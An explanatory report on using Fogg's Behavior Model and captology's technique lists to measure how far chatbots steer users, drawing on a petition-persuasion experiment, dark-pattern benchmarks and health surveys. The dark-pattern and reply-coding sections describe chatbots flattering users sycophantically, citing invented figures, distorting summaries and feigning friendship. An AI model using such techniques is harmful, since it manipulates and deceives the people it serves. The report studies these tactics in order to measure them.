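# Fogg's Behavior Model as a measure of how far chatbots steer what people do

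## Fogg's model: motivation, ability and triggers

The Fogg Behavior Model holds that a person performs a behaviour only when they have enough motivation, enough ability and a trigger, meaning a prompt to act now, all at the same moment. B. J. Fogg, a Stanford researcher, published it in *A behavior model for persuasive design* (2009), a conference paper for people who design websites and phone software. The model belongs to captology, Fogg's name for the study of computers as persuasive technologies. Many of the requests that people got from web pages in 2009 now come from chatbots, so the model is one possible way to work out how, and how far, chatbots change what people do.

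In an experiment reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), British adults talked for about seven minutes with a chatbot that was trying to get them to sign a real petition. To sign, participants then had to go to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click a button. They could give up at any step, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

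Two participants might both talk about nuclear disarmament with a chatbot, after which one signs and the other gets as far as the email field and closes the page. The second person may have cared less about the cause, been in a hurry, or not taken the chatbot's last message as a request to act immediately. Fogg's model is a way of sorting explanations like these, but it can't show whether the first person would have signed without any chatbot. That requires an experiment to measure steering, which is the difference between what users do after dealing with a system and what they would have done without it, whether or not anyone intended the difference.

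The behaviour that Fogg's model explains must be a specific, observable act, which he calls the target behaviour. In an interview with Matt Abrahams (2023), he said that "reading more" is an outcome and too abstract to design for, whereas reading a particular book is a behaviour. By the same standard, completing the petition form is a target behaviour, but "supporting disarmament" is not.

### Motivation

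Motivation is how much a person wants to perform the behaviour at that moment. Fogg sorts its sources into three pairs. The first is pleasure and pain, which work immediately, with little thought about what comes next. The second is hope and fear, which work through anticipation. People join a dating site in hope and update their antivirus software in fear. Hope or fear can outweigh pleasure or pain, as when someone puts up with a flu jab for fear of catching the flu. The third is social acceptance and social rejection, which governs much of everyday behaviour, including what people wear. On a page of his later website, *Three core Motivators, each with two sides*, Fogg calls these pairs sensation, anticipation and belonging.

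A chatbot arguing for disarmament could draw on several of these within a few minutes. It could describe what a warhead does to a city, then a treaty that public pressure might bring closer, then how many other people have already signed. A designer can use the pairs as categories when looking for reasons to act, but Fogg doesn't rank the motivators, and the model doesn't predict which message would work best on a given person.

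Motivation also rises and falls, and in a 2012 talk Fogg described it as a wave. People will do hard things while it is high but only easy ones after it drops. So it matters that the petition question came straight after the conversation. If the model is right, many of the same people would be less willing to fill in the same form if it were sent a week later, even if they still agreed with every argument they had read.

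### Ability

Ability is how easy the behaviour is for that person at that moment. It depends only partly on skill, so a fluent typist holding a crying baby has very little ability to complete a form. Fogg's *Ability* gives three ways to raise it: train the person, supply a tool (a cookbook makes it easier to cook at home), or make the behaviour smaller. He advises designers to train people only when they have no choice, because he thinks people are lazy and mostly resist learning new things. He prefers to make the behaviour smaller, which is why he sometimes says "simplicity" instead of "ability".

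*A behavior model for persuasive design* breaks simplicity into six elements: time, money, physical effort, mental effort, social deviance and non-routine. A behaviour that takes ten minutes isn't simple for someone who doesn't have ten minutes, and one that costs a dollar isn't simple for someone without a dollar. Mental effort is easier to miss, because designers tend to overestimate how much ordinary people want to think. Social deviance means going against what others expect. Wearing pyjamas to a city council meeting would save Fogg the trouble of getting dressed, but the social consequences mean it isn't simple. Routine matters because people find familiar behaviours easy, and will go on buying petrol at the same station even when another one is cheaper.

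Fogg's rule is that simplicity depends on whichever resource is scarcest for the person when the trigger arrives. In mathematical terms, which he does not use, ability is closer to the minimum of six quantities than to their sum. The petition form costs nothing and takes perhaps a minute. Cutting that to thirty seconds helps someone who is about to get off a bus, but not someone whose friends would think it odd to sign a disarmament petition, because time was never the scarce resource for that person. The same form can present different obstacles to different people, or to the same person at different times of day.

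Fogg has revised the list, and his website gives five factors. Some obstacles also don't clearly belong on it. For example, the participant who stopped at the email field needed no money and hardly any time or thought to type an address. If the worry was getting too many campaign emails, that looks like fear, which belongs under motivation. But if the chatbot had mentioned that anyone can unsubscribe with one click, the message could plausibly count as either reducing a fear or making the behaviour easier. A researcher who wants to measure motivation and ability separately has to decide beforehand which questions belong to which.

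### The activation threshold

Fogg draws the model as a graph, with motivation on the vertical axis and ability on the horizontal one. A person facing a given behaviour is a point on the graph. A curved line, the activation threshold, runs down from the top left, where people are highly motivated and the behaviour is hard, to the bottom right, where they hardly care and it is very easy. A trigger produces the behaviour in people above the line but not in those below it.

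His examples fall at different points on the graph. Nearly every visitor to a website can sign up for a newsletter by typing an email address into a form, but a visitor with no interest in the newsletter won't. A person who can't do the maths won't solve a difficult puzzle, however motivated they are. Between these extremes, high motivation can make up for low ability, and high ability can make up for low motivation. Fogg writes that he had very little motivation to buy a new car, but would have bought one if someone had offered it to him for a dollar. The low price would have made the purchase so easy that he needed little motivation.

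This trade-off is called a "compensatory relationship". It supports the model's best-known advice, that a designer who wants more people to do something should often make it easier rather than try to increase their motivation. The trade-off is consistent with the claim that all three elements are necessary only if it has limits. Ease can compensate for weak motivation but not for a complete lack of it, and someone who dislikes cars might turn down even the one-dollar offer.

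How much ease makes up for how much reluctance? The model has no answer, because neither axis has units. The short formula on Fogg's website, in *How Behavior Works*, is "B=MAP", for behaviour, motivation, ability and prompt (the later word for trigger). It looks like a multiplication, but Fogg defines no arithmetic for it. Reading it as a product would get one thing right, since a zero anywhere gives a zero for behaviour. It would also imply that doubling motivation has exactly the same effect as doubling ability, and nobody has said what doubling a motivation would amount to. A more faithful translation is a logical one:

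*The behaviour occurs if, and only if, a trigger is present and the person's combination of motivation and ability lies above the threshold.*

Even this does not specify where the curve lies or how it bends, so the model predicts only the direction of an effect. Given a trigger, more motivation or more ability can move a person across the curve from not acting to acting, but should never move anyone the other way.

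According to the website, whenever a behaviour doesn't occur, at least one of the model's elements was missing. If the only evidence of low motivation is that the person didn't act, no observation could count against that claim. Testing the model therefore requires measurements of motivation and ability that don't depend on the behaviour, which several survey teams have since tried to collect.

### Triggers

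Many earlier theories said that people need the will and the means to act. Fogg credits the oldest three-part model he could find to Lilian Ripple, who wrote in 1955 about motivation, capacity and opportunity among clients of social casework. In *References to related work*, he insists that her terms mean something different from his. He told Abrahams that his own breakthrough was seeing that people also need a trigger.

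A trigger works only if the person notices it, connects it with the target behaviour, and is above the activation threshold when it arrives. A chatbot's closing message can fail on any of these conditions. The user may have stopped reading, may take "it would be wonderful if more people supported this" as a remark when the designer meant it as a request, or may understand the request but not care enough to open the form. Each failure needs a different fix, but they are hard to tell apart from the outside because all three leave the petition unsigned.

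Fogg divides triggers into three kinds according to what the person lacks. Someone who could easily act but doesn't much want to needs a *spark*, a trigger that also motivates, such as a line of text that plays on a fear or a video that inspires hope. Someone who wants to act but finds it hard needs a *facilitator*, which prompts the behaviour while making it easier or showing that it is easy, such as a software update that promises to do everything after one click. Someone who is both willing and able needs only a *signal*, such as a green traffic light, which shows drivers when to go without motivating them or making it easier. Mismatched triggers annoy people who don't want to act, especially when repeated, and frustrate those who want to act but can't.

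In *Prompts tell people to "do it now!"*, Fogg analyses an email that Facebook sent to an account he had neglected. The target behaviour was to sign in, and he classes the email as mostly a facilitator because of its large green button. Its links led to a page for finding friends. New friends would respond to the inactive user, who would respond to them and become active again. Fogg calls this a behaviour chain, and points out that the email didn't start by asking for the harder behaviour. Signing the petition also involves a chain: saying yes, visiting another site, typing a name, giving an email address and clicking. Each step makes its own demands on ability, so a participant can be above the threshold for saying yes but below it for giving the address.

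A single chatbot message can act as spark, facilitator and signal if it gives a reason to sign, explains that the form is short, and then asks for the signature. Fogg also counts any question as a trigger to reply, so a seven-minute conversation contains many triggers to type an answer but perhaps only one or two to sign. Anyone coding a transcript has to distinguish between the two.

Fogg's broad definition of a trigger is convenient but also a weakness. It includes internal triggers, such as hunger or walking through the kitchen, which may send a person to the fridge, so it is hard to think of an action that lacked a trigger. This makes his claim that the model holds for people of all ages and cultures less impressive. The problem is manageable in an experiment, because the researcher controls at least the external triggers and knows when each one appeared.

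In late 2017 Fogg renamed the third element of his model from "trigger" to "prompt". The old name is better for work on chatbots, because *Prompt and system prompt*, from the Norwegian Directorate of Health, defines a prompt as the text that someone sends to a language model to get a response. "The prompt made her sign" could therefore refer to the chatbot's request to the user or to a text that the user never saw. This report always uses "trigger" for Fogg's third element.

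### Behaviour and attitude

The 2009 paper uses "persuasion" to mean only attempts to influence what people do, not their attitudes (how favourably they regard something). Fogg notes that well-known theories of persuasion, such as the elaboration likelihood model, which concerns how carefully people think about a message, dealt instead with information processing and attitude change. He was trying to get away from the assumption that information changes attitudes and that changed attitudes then change behaviour, which he calls the information action fallacy. He told Abrahams that neither link is reliable.

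Many people believe that exercise is good for them and still don't exercise. Attitudes can nonetheless affect behaviour in Fogg's model by changing motivation. For example, someone who comes to believe that disarmament is urgent may be more motivated to sign a petition for it. The attitude is then one of several possible causes of signing, and whether it was strong enough has to be established in each case.

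For a test of chatbots, this means measuring attitude and behaviour directly, as two separate outcomes. Hackenburg and colleagues asked questions about the petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales and counted completed signatures separately. The versions of the chatbot that shifted attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A researcher who had only the questionnaire results would have picked the wrong version as the most effective at getting people to act.

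### Chatbots and experiments: the basics

A web page in 2009 showed every visitor more or less the same text, whereas a chatbot composes its text during the conversation. As Anthropic's *Context windows* explains, the language model behind the company's chatbot, Claude, generates each reply from the instruction, all the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. That reply then becomes part of the input for the next one. The instruction, often called a system prompt, is text that an operator or researcher supplies to set the system's aim or manner, and users don't usually see it. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's own chat apps begin every conversation with one, which among other things encourages the model to discuss topics factually and objectively.

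An instruction to persuade people to sign doesn't determine exactly what each of them will read. If a user mentions a grandfather who worked on submarines, the chatbot can draw on that remark in every later reply, and the eventual trigger may refer to him. The experimenter controls the instruction and can save the transcript, but the persuasion develops during the conversation, partly from what the user types.

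To find out whether such conversations steer people, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without them. No one can observe this for an individual, who either had the conversation or didn't. The usual solution is a randomised comparison, in which researchers assign people to conditions by chance. With enough people, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, patience and everything else. Goldacre and Torgerson (2012), in *Test, Learn, Adapt*, a British government paper that argued for such trials in public policy, explain that the control group shows what would have happened had nothing changed. The average difference in outcome between the groups is the treatment effect.

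Hackenburg and colleagues had their control group talk with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so chatting with a machine can't by itself explain the difference in signatures. The survey also asked the control group about signing, so the explicit request can't explain all of the difference either. In Fogg's terms, much of the effect must come from how the persuasive conversation changed people's motivation or how easy signing seemed. But the effect is an average over a group. If 30 people in 100 sign in the control group and 42 in 100 in the treatment group, the chatbot produced 12 additional signatures per 100 people, and the data don't show which of the 42 signers would otherwise not have signed.

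Those 12 signatures are a difference of 12 percentage points, the natural unit for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. In relative terms, going from 30 to 42 is an increase of 40%, not 12%. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of a standard handbook on reviewing medical trials, explain that the importance of a difference depends on the starting level. A rise of two points from 58% to 60% may be trivial, but a rise from 1% to 3% triples the rate. They also advise reporting a measure of uncertainty with every estimate. The most common is the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study.

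Attitude scales need a different unit, since a point on one questionnaire needn't equal a point on another. Researchers often divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average:

*standardised difference = (average in treatment group − average in control group) ÷ standard deviation*

In their second study, Hackenburg and colleagues report an effect of 19.7 percentage points on signing a petition and 0.15 standard deviations on support for it. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the effect on support is a shift of a little over a fifth of a point. The same shift would give a smaller standardised effect in a group whose opinions varied more. Because the two effects are on different scales, and converting one into the other requires assumptions about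 how the answers are distributed, we can't conclude from these figures alone that the effect on behaviour was large and the effect on attitudes small.

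## Captology's lists of persuasive techniques, applied to chatbots

An experiment that measures a chatbot's effect on petition signatures measures the effect of the whole conversation. If the chatbot praised the user, cited a retired general and explained how short the form was, the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the effect. Researchers need names for such techniques to vary them separately or count them in transcripts, and captology has supplied names since the late 1990s. Some of its lists cover the roles a computer plays for its user, some cover techniques, and one covers the people who intend the persuasion. Separate work catalogues "dark patterns", which are designs that work against the user.

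### The functional triad

In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) distinguished three roles for computers, which he called the functional triad. A computer is a tool when it makes something possible or easier, a medium when it provides an experience such as a simulation, and a social actor when people respond to it as they would to a person. In one of his examples, an office recycling bin could act as a tool by weighing the paper and calculating how many trees the recycling had saved. As a medium, it could show a picture of a tree that grows as the paper piles up, and as a social actor it could thank people aloud.

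Fogg expected each role to persuade in its own way. Tools lower barriers or make a behaviour seem achievable, media let people see cause and effect, and social actors offer support or disapproval. A chatbot for people who want to stop smoking could play all three roles in one paragraph by calculating the weekly cost of cigarettes, describing a morning without a cough and congratulating the user on reaching day three. Fogg's 2003 book *Persuasive Technology* describes most products as mixtures of the three roles, so chatbots fit the triad. But the triad is too coarse for coding chatbot messages, because many would get all three labels.

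Atkinson (2006) raises a more basic objection in *Captology*, a critical review of the book. A computer is always a medium, even when it works as a calculator, so "medium" can't be one role among three. Atkinson would rename that category "simulations". Atkinson also rejects "social actor", because people respond socially to anything that imitates human manners and the machine has no social life of its own. That may be right, but it matters little for a test of chatbots, which only needs to establish whether users respond to the praise.

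### The seven persuasive tools

The book also divides persuasive tools into seven types, which are closer to what a coder needs. A chatbot for someone who has to take a tablet every day could use all seven. *Reduction* makes the behaviour simpler, such as by ordering the repeat prescription. *Tunnelling* leads the user through a fixed sequence of steps, such as questions about side effects. *Tailoring* fits the content to the person, and *suggestion* proposes an act at the right moment, perhaps just before breakfast. *Self-monitoring* takes over the tedious work of keeping a record. *Surveillance* lets somebody else, such as a nurse at the clinic, see that record. *Conditioning* reinforces the behaviour with rewards, such as congratulations after every tablet.

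Fogg insists that surveillance must be overt, and in his chapter on ethics he lists surveillance and conditioning among methods that raise red flags.

### Whose intention?

In the 1998 paper, Fogg defines persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change behaviours, feelings or thoughts. An attempt requires an intention, so a rainstorm may cause people to buy umbrellas, but it doesn't persuade them to. Fogg holds that machines have no intentions, so the intent behind a persuasive computer must come from a person. The intent is *endogenous* if it comes from the people who made the technology, as with a video game that its designers hope will teach children healthy habits. It is *exogenous* if it comes from someone who gives the technology to another person, such as a mother who buys her son an electronic organiser hoping he will become more organised. It is *autogenous* if users adopt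 the technology to change themselves, as dieters do with a calorie counter.

Fogg admits that the types of intent can overlap, and chatbots make them harder to separate. The language model behind a petition chatbot may be a general-purpose system whose developer never thought about petitions. The intent to win signatures comes from the campaigner who writes its instruction. That intent is endogenous if the instruction is part of the design, but exogenous if the campaigner is only passing on someone else's product.

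Fogg wanted captology to concentrate on endogenous intent because designers build their strategies into the product, where researchers can study them, whereas the other two types get much of their power from outside circumstances. The 2003 book draws the boundary more sharply: "Captology does not include unintended consequences". Atkinson, who takes this sentence from an earlier review by Robert Johnson, calls the omission an oversight in both theory and design. Atkinson concedes that an unintended effect isn't persuasion, because persuading people means getting them to adopt the behaviour the designer intended. But a discipline that aims to change behaviour should also take responsibility for the changes it causes by accident, which Atkinson proposes calling "compusuasion".

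Fogg's 1998 paper does make it a duty of researchers to assess unintended side-effects, and his book discusses who is responsible for them, but he treated them as a matter of ethics and left them out of the field's definition. Others in the field have since studied them directly. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe and Cugelman, 2016), for example, covers behaviour-change interventions with unintended negative outcomes. Atkinson's wider scope is more useful for measuring steering, because steering includes influence that no designer planned. A coder who looks only for techniques the operator asked for will miss any flattery the model adds on its own.

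### The Persuasive Systems Design model

Fogg's triad doesn't explain how a developer should turn a principle into working software, which *Persuasive Systems Design* (Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa, 2009) tries to do. Its model starts by analysing the situation in three parts. The *intent* covers who the persuader is, using Fogg's three types, and whether the aim is to change attitudes, behaviour or both. The *event* covers the problem, the user's goals and circumstances, and the technology. The *strategy* covers the message and its route. A direct route offers arguments to people who will weigh them, and an indirect route offers simple cues to people in a hurry or less inclined to think.

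The designer then chooses among 28 principles, in four groups of seven:

| Group | What it supports | Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Primary task | Doing the thing itself | Reduction, tunnelling, tailoring, personalisation, self-monitoring, simulation, rehearsal |
| Dialogue | Feedback that keeps users moving towards their goal | Praise, rewards, reminders, suggestion, similarity, liking, social role |
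| System credibility | Belief in the system | Trustworthiness, expertise, surface credibility, real-world feel, authority, third-party endorsements, verifiability |
| Social support | Motivation through other people | Social learning, social comparison, normative influence, social facilitation, cooperation, competition, recognition |

Each principle comes with a sample requirement, such as "System should remind users of their target behavior", and an example of software that meets it. This format suits chatbots because an operator could paste many of the requirements into an instruction almost unchanged.

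Five of Fogg's seven tools are in the table. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa rejected surveillance because people often can't choose whether anyone observes them, and conditioning because it is often not done openly. They also split tailoring into "tailoring", for content that suits a group of users, and "personalisation", for content that suits one person. Elsewhere in this text, tailoring means fitting persuasion to one user. They dropped reciprocity, the tendency to return favours, because it is a characteristic of users, not a feature of software.

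Captology defines a persuasive system as one that works without coercion or deception. This is a reasonable rule for designers, but it is incomplete for classifying what chatbots write. An invented quotation from a doctor looks like a use of the authority principle, but the definition doesn't count it as persuasion because it is deceptive.

### Dark patterns

Research on dark patterns covers the techniques that the 2009 model leaves out. Harry Brignull introduced the term in 2010 for manipulative website designs, such as pre-ticked boxes. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines dark patterns as design practices that manipulate users' behaviour against their intention, often for profit. It cites one survey that found thousands of instances across 11,000 shopping websites, and another that found at least one in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps.

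For chatbots they use six categories, some of them adapted from website research:

- *Brand bias*: the chatbot favours its own company or products.
- *User retention*: it tries to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what it is.
- *Sycophancy*: it is even slightly dishonest in order to reinforce what the user already believes.
- *Anthropomorphisation*: it gives the impression of being a person.
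- *Harmful generation*: it produces harmful content, such as misinformation.
- *Sneaking*: it changes the meaning of a text that the user asked it to summarise or rephrase.

Of the six categories, harmful generation is the hardest to see as an attempt at influence, or even as something that could influence someone. In one test item, the user asks for an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets. A chatbot that writes it does something dangerous, but it follows the user's intention, so this is hardly a dark pattern by the definition above.

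*DarkPatterns-LLM* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and Khan, 2025) classifies manipulative text into seven categories of harm: legal or power-related, psychological, emotional, physical, economic, societal, and harm to autonomy. A false deadline and a fake friendship can therefore get the same label if both cost the user money. This classification is useful for deciding which outputs matter most, but not for working out why a user acted.

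### From techniques to motivation, ability and triggers

Fogg published his seven tools six years before the behaviour model, and they don't correspond neatly to its three factors. The table below shows one way to match techniques from the different lists to those factors. The last two rows are dark patterns that Kran and colleagues mention but didn't test. Nagging means repeating a request, and confirmshaming means wording a refusal so that people feel ashamed to choose it.

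| Technique | Example in a chatbot | Closest factor | Another factor it could fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction | Opens the petition form for the user | Ability | Trigger, if the open form also tells the user to act |
| Tunnelling | Asks for one detail at a time | Ability | Trigger, since each question requests the next step |
| Tailoring | Returns to something the user said earlier | Motivation | Ability, if it fits an explanation to what the user knows |
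| Suggestion | Proposes signing once the user agrees with an argument | Trigger | Motivation, if it includes a reason |
| Self-monitoring | Shows how many tablets the user took this week | Motivation | Trigger, if today's tablet is missing |
| Surveillance | Mentions that the clinic can see the record | Motivation | None obvious |
| Conditioning | Congratulates the user after each tablet | Motivation | Ability, once repetition makes the act routine |
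| Reminder | Sends a message at breakfast time | Trigger | Ability, since the user no longer has to remember |
| Authority | Quotes the health ministry | Motivation | Ability, if it saves the user the effort of checking |
| Social comparison | Compares the user's record with other people's | Motivation | None obvious |
| Nagging | Asks again after a refusal | Trigger | Motivation, if giving in ends the annoyance |
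| Confirmshaming | Offers "No, I don't care about war" as the way to decline | Motivation | Ability, since refusing becomes socially awkward |

A technique's name doesn't determine which factor in Fogg's model it affects, even when the people who defined the technique apply the label. Oinas-Kukkonen and Harjumaa give, as an example of reduction, an online test that shows smokers how much money they would save by quitting. This fits their definition, under which reduction may increase the ratio of benefit to cost. But the test gives smokers a better reason to quit, which is motivation in Fogg's model, without making quitting any easier.

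### Coding a single reply

Suppose a user has told a disarmament chatbot about a grandfather who worked on submarines. An invented reply might read:

> You've clearly thought about this more than most people. With your grandfather's years on submarines, your name would carry weight. More than 4,000 people have signed this week, and the form takes less than a minute. Shall I open it for you?

The opening sentence is praise, which works on motivation through social acceptance. It would probably also count as sycophancy if the definition covers any hollow flattery. Kran and colleagues' definition requires a dishonest attempt to reinforce the user's beliefs. A coder can't tell from the transcript whether the praise is dishonest, because it doesn't show how much thought the user has given to disarmament.

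The remark about the grandfather is tailoring in Fogg's list and personalisation in the later one. Both coders would probably file it under motivation. The figure of 4,000 signatures could be normative influence (pressure to do as others do) or social facilitation (knowing that others are doing the same thing at the same time), but the factor is motivation either way. Whether the figure is true matters more, because citing it is deception if the chatbot made it up. Someone has to check the petition to find out whether it did.

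"The form takes less than a minute" is harder to code. A strict coder would say that no reduction has taken place, because the chatbot didn't make the form any shorter. Another would code it as ability, because the user may have expected the form to take ten minutes and signing now seems easier.

The final question is a trigger, but only for typing "yes", so a coder who counts only triggers for signing might leave it out. The offer to open the form saves the user a click, so it could also count as ability.

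Researchers can measure this kind of disagreement by having two people code the same texts separately. The percentage of matching codes is misleading on its own, because coders who rarely use a label will agree most of the time by both leaving it out. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports how often two coders agreed on which chatbot messages contained dark patterns. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot instructed to use dark patterns at fixed points. The two lead authors then coded 150 of the chatbot's messages without knowing which were supposed to contain a dark pattern. They agreed on whether one was present in 90.7% of messages. Each coder found dark patterns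 in 47 messages, so they would have agreed on about 57% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.907 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about 0.78, which is substantial agreement by the usual convention. When they also had to name the category, they agreed on 88.0%.

This is encouraging, but the task was easier than coding the petition reply. The instructions asked for blatant examples, such as a first-person claim to remember the smell of bread, and the coders only had to choose one of five categories or none. Even so, one coder recognised only five of the eight messages written as sneaking, and the other recognised seven.

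### Instructions and benchmarks

Developers can use the lists to make a chatbot more persuasive. In *Persuasive Prompting*, Wu, Dolata and colleagues (2025) turned established persuasion strategies into guidelines for writing a chatbot's instructions. Their chatbot is meant to help people with chronic diseases keep to their treatment between consultations by applying the strategies systematically and adapting them to each patient. They tried the guidelines in a digital health application as a proof of concept, which can show that the approach is workable but not that it helps patients keep to their treatment better. Researchers would also have to code the transcripts to see which strategies the chatbot used.

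Kran and colleagues used their categories to test language models. They wrote a description of each dark pattern and some prompts meant to provoke it, then had language models generate more prompts, for a total of 660. They gave every prompt to 14 models. Three language models, some of which were also being tested, judged each of the 9,240 responses. On average, the judges found the relevant pattern in 48% of responses, with rates ranging from 13% for sycophancy to 79% for sneaking. Because the prompts were meant to provoke dark patterns, the 48% figure does not estimate how often people encounter them in ordinary use. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

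The three judges' agreement with human annotators also varied by category, with kappas of 0.90 to 0.98 for harmful generation but only 0.42 to 0.56 for sneaking. For sycophancy, one judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, agreed with the humans on 89% of examples but had a kappa of just 0.27, because most of the examples they agreed on contained no sycophancy.

Comparing results across studies is risky even when the labels match, because a model could score well on one study's version of a technique and badly on another's. DarkBench uses "sneaking" to mean distorting the user's own text, whereas Poonsiriwong and colleagues use it to mean introducing a topic the user never raised as though it followed naturally. DarkBench tests for "brand bias" towards the chatbot's maker, while their version involves favouring one hotel over another.

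### What users do

Fogg argued in 1998 that captology should use behaviour change as its test, partly because researchers can measure it without relying on self-reports. Labelling a chatbot's message as an example of a persuasive technique does not measure behaviour change. The DarkBench evaluation involved no users, so its scores describe what the models wrote and don't show whether anyone would have acted differently after reading it.

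The Paris experiment did record what people chose. Participants went along with the chatbot in 77.0% of cases after a sycophantic message, the highest figure for any of the five patterns, although they flagged only 4.0% of those messages as manipulative. These figures don't show how much the flattery changed people's choices, because every participant received it, always with a suggestion that many people might have accepted anyway. If 75% would have accepted the same suggestion without the compliment, the compliment raised acceptance by two percentage points, but if 80% would have, it lowered acceptance by three.

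The researchers randomised protection against the chatbot. In one condition, an animated dog barked whenever a separate model detected a dark pattern, and participants could dismiss the warning without replying. These participants complied with 53.7% of the steered recommendations, against 71.7% in the group without any protection. That difference of 18 percentage points is the effect of the warning, not of the chatbot's steering. Some of it may come from the warning putting participants off restaurants they would have liked.

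## Surveys that tested whether the model predicts behaviour

Sorting a chatbot's messages by whether they work on motivation, ability or triggers is useful only if those three factors predict what people do. Much of the survey evidence comes from one researcher, Sohail Agha, who has applied Fogg's model to health behaviour in Africa and South Asia, partly while at the Stanford lab Fogg founded. The surveys ask people how motivated and able they are to do something, such as get a vaccine, and whether they have done it.

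### Turning the model into questions

Agha (2022), in *Use of a Practitioner-Friendly Behavior Model to Identify Factors Associated with COVID-19*, analysed four surveys, each about a different behaviour. Two were short online surveys with one question per factor. In July 2021, 496 Nigerian healthcare workers rated how important the COVID-19 vaccine was for their health (motivation) and how easy it was to get (ability). In 2020, 1,136 women in two Indian states answered similar questions about iron folate, a supplement against anaemia. Agha counted people as highly motivated only if they chose "very important" and as highly able only if they chose "very easy". Everyone else counted as low, including people one step below the top of the scale.

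The other two were older household surveys that were not designed around Fogg's model. One covered 617 married men in Pakistani cities in 2009, and the other covered 618 sexually experienced women aged 14 to 24 in three Nigerian states in 2018. Agha sorted their questions into the model's categories. The Pakistani survey had 14 items on motivation and 15 on ability, and the Nigerian survey had 23 on motivation and 18 on ability. Each answer that favoured the behaviour scored a point, and those in the top quarter on each scale counted as high in motivation or ability.

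Longer scales usually measure a factor better than a single question, but these had gaps. The Pakistani survey had no questions on time or routine, and the Nigerian one had none on time, money or physical effort. Agha counts embarrassment about buying condoms as mental effort, and so as part of ability, although it could equally be fear of social rejection, which is a motivator. Some of the Nigerian ability questions also come close to asking about the behaviour itself, so the ability score would predict the outcome whether or not Fogg's model is right. For example, young women scored a point for carrying condoms, and the outcome was whether they used a modern contraceptive.

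Splitting each scale into high and low also loses information. Agha checked for this and concluded that the split made no substantive difference, but among the healthcare workers it lowered the correlation between ability and vaccination from 0.51 to 0.43. The split version of ability therefore accounts for 18% of the variation in vaccination, compared with 26% for the full scale.

The split put each person into one of four groups. In all four surveys, people with high motivation and low ability behaved much like people with low motivation and high ability, so Agha merged these two groups. The similarity fits Fogg's idea that each factor can make up for the other. This idea is one of the model's more distinctive claims, but readers can't check it from the merged figures.

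### Odds ratios of 8 to 35

In every survey, people high on both factors were the most likely to have done the behaviour, and people low on both were the least likely.

| Group and behaviour | Both low | One high | Both high | Adjusted odds ratio, both high against both low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian healthcare workers: at least one COVID-19 dose | 24.8% | 56.2% | 89.4% | 27 |
| Pakistani men: condom at last sex with their wife | 6.7% | 25.2% | 44.4% | 35 |
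| Indian women: recent use of iron folate | 12.5% | 27.7% | 63.6% | 9 |
| Young Nigerian women: current use of a modern contraceptive | 14.0% | 43.7% | 61.4% | 8 |

The odds of a behaviour are the number of people who did it divided by the number who didn't. Among healthcare workers who were high on both factors, 89.4% had received a dose of the vaccine and 10.6% hadn't, so the odds were about 8.4. Among those low on both, the odds were 24.8 to 75.2, or about 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 26, and adjusting for differences such as region, age and occupation brings it to 27. The first group was 3.6 times as likely to have had the vaccine, not 27 times, because an odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages.

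Odds ratios can also give a misleading ranking. The Pakistani men have the largest odds ratio in the table, 35, but the smallest gap in percentage points, 38. Their raw percentages give an odds ratio of only 11. Part of the difference probably comes from the type of statistical model, which estimates odds for individuals and tends to produce larger ratios than a comparison of groups. The 95% confidence interval for the reported ratio is also wide, from 15 to 83.

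If motivation and ability are each of little use without the other, the percentages should rise only a little from "both low" to "one high", and a lot from "one high" to "both high". Only the Indian women clearly show this pattern, with rises of 15 and then 36 points. The rises are 31 and 33 points for the healthcare workers, about 19 each for the Pakistani men, and 30 and 18 for the young Nigerian women. In these three groups, motivation and ability look more like separate advantages that add up. This doesn't refute the model, because "low" meant anything short of the top answer or the top quarter, and many people in the low groups may already have been above the activation threshold.

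### Caregivers who acted without seeing a message

The 2022 study didn't test the trigger, the model's third factor. Two of its surveys asked people about advertising, but Agha treated the answers as background characteristics. Agha and Nsofor included the trigger in *HPV vaccine uptake among adolescent girls in Nigeria* (2025). They surveyed 4,830 caregivers of girls aged 9 to 17 about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes cervical cancer. Caregivers counted as highly motivated if they strongly agreed that getting the girl vaccinated was important to them, and as highly able if they strongly agreed that they knew where to get the vaccine. Agha and Nsofor also asked them whether they had seen or heard any advertisement or message about the vaccine in the last three months. The table gives the percentage in each group who said that a girl in their care had received the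 vaccine.

| Caregiver's answer | All caregivers | Saw a message | Saw no message |
|---|---|---|---|
| High motivation | 61.0% | 76.1% | 26.1% |
| Lower motivation | 46.3% | 63.9% | 12.4% |
| High ability | 71.8% | 80.5% | 37.0% |
| Lower ability | 43.2% | 62.4% | 13.6% |
| Everyone | 53.9% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

Seeing a message made the biggest difference, 51 percentage points, compared with 29 for ability and 15 for motivation. When Agha and Nsofor adjusted for all the factors together, the odds ratios were 6.9 for seeing a message, 2.1 for ability and 1.3 for motivation. The confidence interval for motivation ran from 0.96 to 1.73, so the data are compatible with no association.

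They then looked for interactions, where the link between one factor and vaccination depends on another factor. They report that motivation and ability mattered more among caregivers who had seen no message. The table supports this, though the difference is small for motivation, where the gap is 13.7 points among those who saw no message and 12.2 among those who did. For ability, the gaps are 23.4 and 18.1 points. Some counts elsewhere in the paper look like misprints, but the ones behind these percentages agree with the group totals.

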